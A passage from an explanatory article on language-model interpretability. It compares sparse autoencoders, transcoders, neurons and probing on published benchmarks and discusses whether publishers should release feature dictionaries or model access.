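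Stricter versions did worse on most tests. With fixed directions, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, which text activates a feature is largely random, and only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. The exception was detection, where features with fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as fully trained ones. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any given concept by luck.

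Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. Good reconstruction and high label scores are therefore not enough to show that a published autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses.

Better training might fix this. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga expects autoencoders to work well in future, despite having found them no help in research so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better for probing, though the difference could have been due to chance.

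In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained on artificial data and raised the average recovery score from 0.51 to 0.91 by rescaling the inputs. When they generated the data differently, the same kind of rescaling lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to know whether rescaling would help or hurt recovery there.

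### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Researchers adopted autoencoders and transcoders largely because single neurons seemed to have too many meanings. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin had earlier worked with EleutherAI on the skip transcoder.

A transcoder feature, like a neuron, has one direction it reads from the MLP's input and another it writes to the output. Neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations, so the team treats each neuron as two possible features. The team counts a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if both its directions have a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

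The team examined 13 published transcoders, including Google's Gemma Scope 2. The table shows some results from about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Publisher | Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| mwhanna, a Hugging Face user | Qwen3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
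| OpenMOSS, narrow | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| OpenMOSS, wide | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active far more often than the rest. This helps explain an apparent conflict with *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. They counted each feature once, regardless of how often it was active.

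The neuron features also seem to be the most faithful part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in input affect the output of an MLP and of its transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP. The neuron features alone matched that, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. In most of their tests, most of the features that reappeared with a new random seed were also neuron features.

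They then tried doing without the transcoder, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and training a small correction to the MLP's output. This changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although the neurons reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Ye and colleagues had similar results with autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. On a test of concept detection, the autoencoder scored 0.846 and the neurons 0.827 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.879 and 0.876 for Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons in versions of the two models with random weights, which have learned nothing, still scored 0.798 and 0.837, so the test doesn't separate good features from bad ones very well.

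This doesn't make OpenAI's 2023 neuron labels more reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only when the neurons were most strongly activated. At weaker activations, the neurons had more mixed meanings. Huang and colleagues had earlier found OpenAI's labels incomplete for much the same reason.

Transcoders are also much better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the team found the best-matching transcoder feature and neuron, and looked at the text that activated each most. The feature's text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. Some transcoder features combine a few neurons into a feature with a clearer meaning. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder had features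 just for red.

The team did not study autoencoders on the residual stream, the kind that OpenAI, Qwen and Goodfire published. Those read the combined output of many layers, so no single set of neurons could replace them. But for someone tracing computations through the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, the model's own neurons already provide much of what Gemma Scope 2's transcoders offer.

### Looking for unknown concepts

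AxBench and the probing study both started with a concept and compared how well different methods handled it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this is the wrong job for an autoencoder. Difference in means can't produce a concept that nobody has thought of, because somebody must first collect examples of it. An autoencoder needs no such examples, so researchers can use it to look for an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of patients' health. Qwen used autoencoders this way to search for safety features that no training example had activated.

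Kantamneni and colleagues provide some support for this view, although they don't present it that way. One of their features seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The team checked those sentences and found that many of the labels were wrong. A panel of three language models later gave different labels to about 25% of the sentences in a sample. Another feature, meant to separate human writing from AI writing, mostly responded to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

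The team later showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems, and counted this against autoencoders. But the autoencoder's features first led the team to look. An autoencoder also splits the answer to a researcher's question into several parts that she can read separately, while a probe gives a single direction.

A flawed dictionary does less harm when researchers use it for discovery. If a feature turns out to be meaningless, they lose only the time spent checking it. Failing to find a concept is still weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because rare features are the hardest to recover and training with another seed might have produced the missing one.

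### Dictionaries or access

A publisher with a limited budget may have to choose between making dictionaries and giving people access to models. A dictionary commits its users to one method, while people who use NDIF or download Pythia and its checkpoints can compute a difference in means, train a probe or study neurons. They can also change methods when the field does. The field has already moved from neurons to autoencoders, then to transcoders, and partly back to neurons.

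This commitment matters most for closed models. Someone who distrusts Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B can study the model directly, but GPT-4's weights aren't public, so there is no such alternative to OpenAI's features.

A user with only access can easily gather a hundred or so examples per concept, but still has to write the code, choose a layer and check the result. A student browsing labelled features on Neuronpedia can skip most of that. Even Kantamneni and colleagues name Neuronpedia's existing tools as a practical advantage of autoencoders. Participants in the German trial of NDIF's software already had access but also wanted tools.

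The critics also needed published dictionaries. If Google and OpenMOSS had released only models, Wu, Kantamneni, Shabalin and their colleagues would have had to train the dictionaries themselves, and defenders of autoencoders could have blamed the results on poor training.

Access is still the better choice for a publisher that can't provide both access and autoencoders. Users with access can run every method that beat autoencoders in these tests, and can also train their own autoencoders.

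Researchers can also build on published dictionaries that aren't autoencoders. With AxBench, Wu and colleagues released dictionaries made with difference in means and ReFT-r1, covering about 16,000 concepts. Users can look up a concept and take its direction, as they would with an autoencoder, and anyone can add a concept without retraining the rest. But the list of concepts came from the labels on Gemma Scope's features, so this alternative still depended on published autoencoders.
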